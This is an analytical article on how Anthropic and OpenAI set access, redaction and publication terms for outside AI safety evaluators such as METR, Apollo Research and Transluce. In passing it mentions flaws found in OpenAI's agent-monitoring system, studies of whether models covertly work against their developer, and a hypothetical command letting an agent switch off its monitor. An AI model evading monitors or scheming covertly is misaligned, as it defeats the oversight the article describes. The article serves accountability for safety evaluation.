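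Reuters reported on those talks on 13 October. According to two unnamed people familiar with them, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. The ideas under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but a broad definition of "confidential" can give the company a veto over what an evaluator publishes, since almost everything the evaluator learns inside the company is non-public.

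Anthropic answered that it was inaccurate to say it sought significant control in all of its discussions, which is not a full denial. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

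Anthropic had apparently begun to soften its position by 8 October, so the published story cannot have caused the first change, although reporters' questions might have. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access.

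METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

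### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's terms are the best of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Reuters describes them as follows.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | More information | Similar to an employee's |
| Who approves publication | Anthropic | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| What Anthropic may redact | It can withhold approval of the report | Some information; Anthropic has not publicly listed the categories | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture |
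| Can the evaluator challenge redactions publicly? | No such right announced | Yes | Yes, without revealing the missing information |
| Evaluator | SecureBio | None named | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Checking such a chapter for dangerous details is reasonable, but a right to approve the whole report goes much further. Anthropic could use that right to withhold a harmless sentence saying that its safeguards were inadequate. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and there is no sign that Anthropic has blocked anything SecureBio wrote.

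Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Waiting is sensible if Anthropic wants to see how well an evaluator protects secrets. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, which could make its report less blunt even if nobody mentions the incentive.

At the third tier, METR's right to dispute a redaction is a valuable safeguard. If Anthropic removed a damaging result and called it architecture, METR could tell readers that it disagreed, and they might then imagine a worse result than the one removed. That risk should discourage Anthropic from making weak claims of secrecy. But METR still can't publish the result, and the exception for model architecture is awkward because readers may need those details to judge the risk.

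Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator stations permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, while bank inspectors work for the regulator and are not chosen by the bank.

### What evaluators have agreed to leave out

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest example of a company influencing a report without a veto over its conclusions. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood Research two days on its premises, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

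METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. They were also unusually candid in admitting that worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Unlike a redaction, a tone softened to protect future access isn't visible on the page, and readers would not have known about this influence if METR and Redwood had not disclosed it.

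The two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, accepted tighter terms for a separate pilot at OpenAI, in which one researcher from each tested the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked there from 21 July to 11 August and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. On 22 October the nonprofits published only a broad summary, as they had agreed. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and the nonprofits said that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected more openness in future.

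Nine days earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot began in July, so OpenAI may have been describing newer terms, but its statement did not match METR's next report on the company.

The summary came out 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI said that by then it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. Nobody should publish a working method for evading a monitoring system, so part of the delay was probably justified. Outsiders can't tell how much, because they don't know when OpenAI finished the repairs or when the evaluators finished writing.

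On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News reports that the data and interviews behind one of them ran until late October, so any delay was short. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving some of its more detailed estimates. More troubling, METR acknowledged in a passage quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In the spring METR had been able to tell readers that almost nothing of this kind was missing.

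Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a strong interest in what investors read. It still let the report appear before the sale, although news that its research had sped up would not necessarily have put investors off. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the work for the report began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The report therefore does not test the terms METR obtained in October. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis could be a useful check, but a company that sees an evaluator's draft early could also use the time to publish its own version first.

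### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its embedded programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI described the work as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Transluce published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on every request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

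Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A finding about such a model could be the most important one of the evaluation, but the public would have to wait for it until OpenAI released the model or announced the problem.

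Two features of the agreement make it harder to suppress findings quietly. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives cannot hide a result from the people who oversee them. Disputes can go to the same committee. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of OpenAI's own governance and has not promised to overrule managers who want something kept secret.

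Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports on whether models might work covertly against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the agreement, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is close to the test suggested earlier for reviews of staff papers, whether the company would raise the same objection to a flattering result. The test will be hard to apply because OpenAI can probably find a confidential detail in almost any finding it dislikes. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organization's right to discuss the limits of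 its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo accepted a stricter rule for conversations. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true account when the only evidence is an employee's memory.

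If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Six weeks earlier, it had dismissed three safety researchers in the dispute over informal contacts with evaluators, so cautious employees might not want to speak to assessors.

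Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors could investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. The three dismissed researchers, who made similar criticisms, are also in a dispute with the company. But their objection about access is easy to check against Transluce's description of its own terms, which supports it.

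Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, seems less like an outside examiner than the others because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future sale to the company it assesses is still a competing interest that readers should know about.

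### When rivals test each other

A competitor has an incentive to find a company's faults and none to protect its reputation. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Both published their results on 27 August.

Like journal reviewers, the two companies assessed each other's work. Neither could delay the other's models, which were already on sale. Either could have embarrassed the other with a harsh report, but the other could have published one in return the same day. This arrangement resembles the reciprocal reviewing pairs that AAAI banned from its conference. It may encourage politeness more than sabotage.

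The published results mixed praise with criticism. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic rated two of OpenAI's reasoning models as well aligned as its own or better, but found concerning behaviour in two general-purpose ones. OpenAI praised how Anthropic's models handled conflicting instructions, but was less impressed by their resistance to jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get around a model's safeguards. A rival that wanted only to do damage would not have published the praise. Both companies also said their newer models had improved, which softened the criticism of the old ones.

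Testing released models largely avoids the argument over confidentiality, because others can test the same products and challenge a biased result. However, the companies relaxed some safeguards for each other, so an outsider could not have repeated every test exactly. Testing unreleased models this way would be much harder, because if Anthropic would rather not show METR certain details of its architecture, it is unlikely to show them to OpenAI.

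### What outside standards add

An evaluator negotiating alone can give up one term to win another. A common standard would give it a benchmark to cite. Transluce says it will document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If all evaluators report their conditions the same way, readers can compare a review done with full access to one done under tight restrictions. They can also see when a company gives one evaluator better terms than another.

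Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access for research after release. The company still chooses the evaluators, but it must publish the criteria it uses to assess applications.

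The Code does more than AEF-1 to prevent delay because it sets a time limit. A company that signs the Code must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, including the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The company could abuse that exception, but it would have to argue that publication was dangerous, which is harder than arguing that it was inconvenient.

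These provisions concern models already on the market, so they do less for embedded evaluators who find something wrong with a model used only inside the company. Evaluators can at least use AEF-1 to expose a restriction on such findings, as Transluce has done, but the restriction still applies.

### Confidentiality and delay

Companies are right to worry about the confidential information evaluators take away with them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier that year and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works at several companies is an attractive target because it may hold secrets from all of them. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods for assessors. A ban on working for competitors would protect more secrets, but if it covered whole organisations,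 each evaluator would depend on a single company. By November METR had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so no such ban can have applied to METR as a whole.

How long a finding should stay confidential depends on what it is. Suppose an evaluator discovers a command that lets an AI agent switch off its monitor, and also discovers that managers ignored two warnings about it. The company needs time, perhaps three weeks, to fix the monitor before the command becomes public, but it has no such reason to keep the ignored warnings secret. The evaluator could publish those at once in general terms and add the technical account after the repair. If the contract treats both findings as one confidential report, the evaluator can't disclose the embarrassing finding about the managers until the monitor is fixed.

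Companies can delay a report in several ways, and most of the terms agreed in 2026 cover only one or two of them.

| Way of holding up a finding | Term that prevents or exposes it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to approve the report | Right to publish without approval | METR at Anthropic; Transluce at OpenAI, except for results on internal-only models |
| Calling inconvenient evidence confidential | A short list of permitted redactions, with a right to dispute them publicly | METR at Anthropic |
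| Withholding records or access | A public list of requests and refusals | Transluce at OpenAI |
| Refusing to confirm what staff said | Right to report the refusal | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Taking months to read a draft | A deadline after which the evaluator may publish | Evaluators covered by the EU Code |
| Inviting a gentler evaluator next time | Appointment and funding by someone else | None known |

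Deadlines deserve more attention than they have received, because without one an evaluator's report can stay in review as long as a staff paper can. In October, METR asked for timely publication, but Anthropic is not known to have accepted a fixed limit. OpenAI's protocols provide for publication and disclosure periods.

Evaluators could protect themselves a little without permission to publish details. An evaluator could post a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it was finished, as researchers can do to date a finding. If the full text later became public, readers could confirm that it was the version finished that day and see what the company had removed from any published version. The hash would reveal none of the company's secrets, though the company might well object to the public learning that a finished report existed.

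None of this helps an evaluator the company does not invite back. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic has suggested, would remove the financial part of that threat. But the company could still decide whom to let in, unless a law gave that choice to a regulator, as the law does for bank inspectors, to whom Anthropic compared METR.
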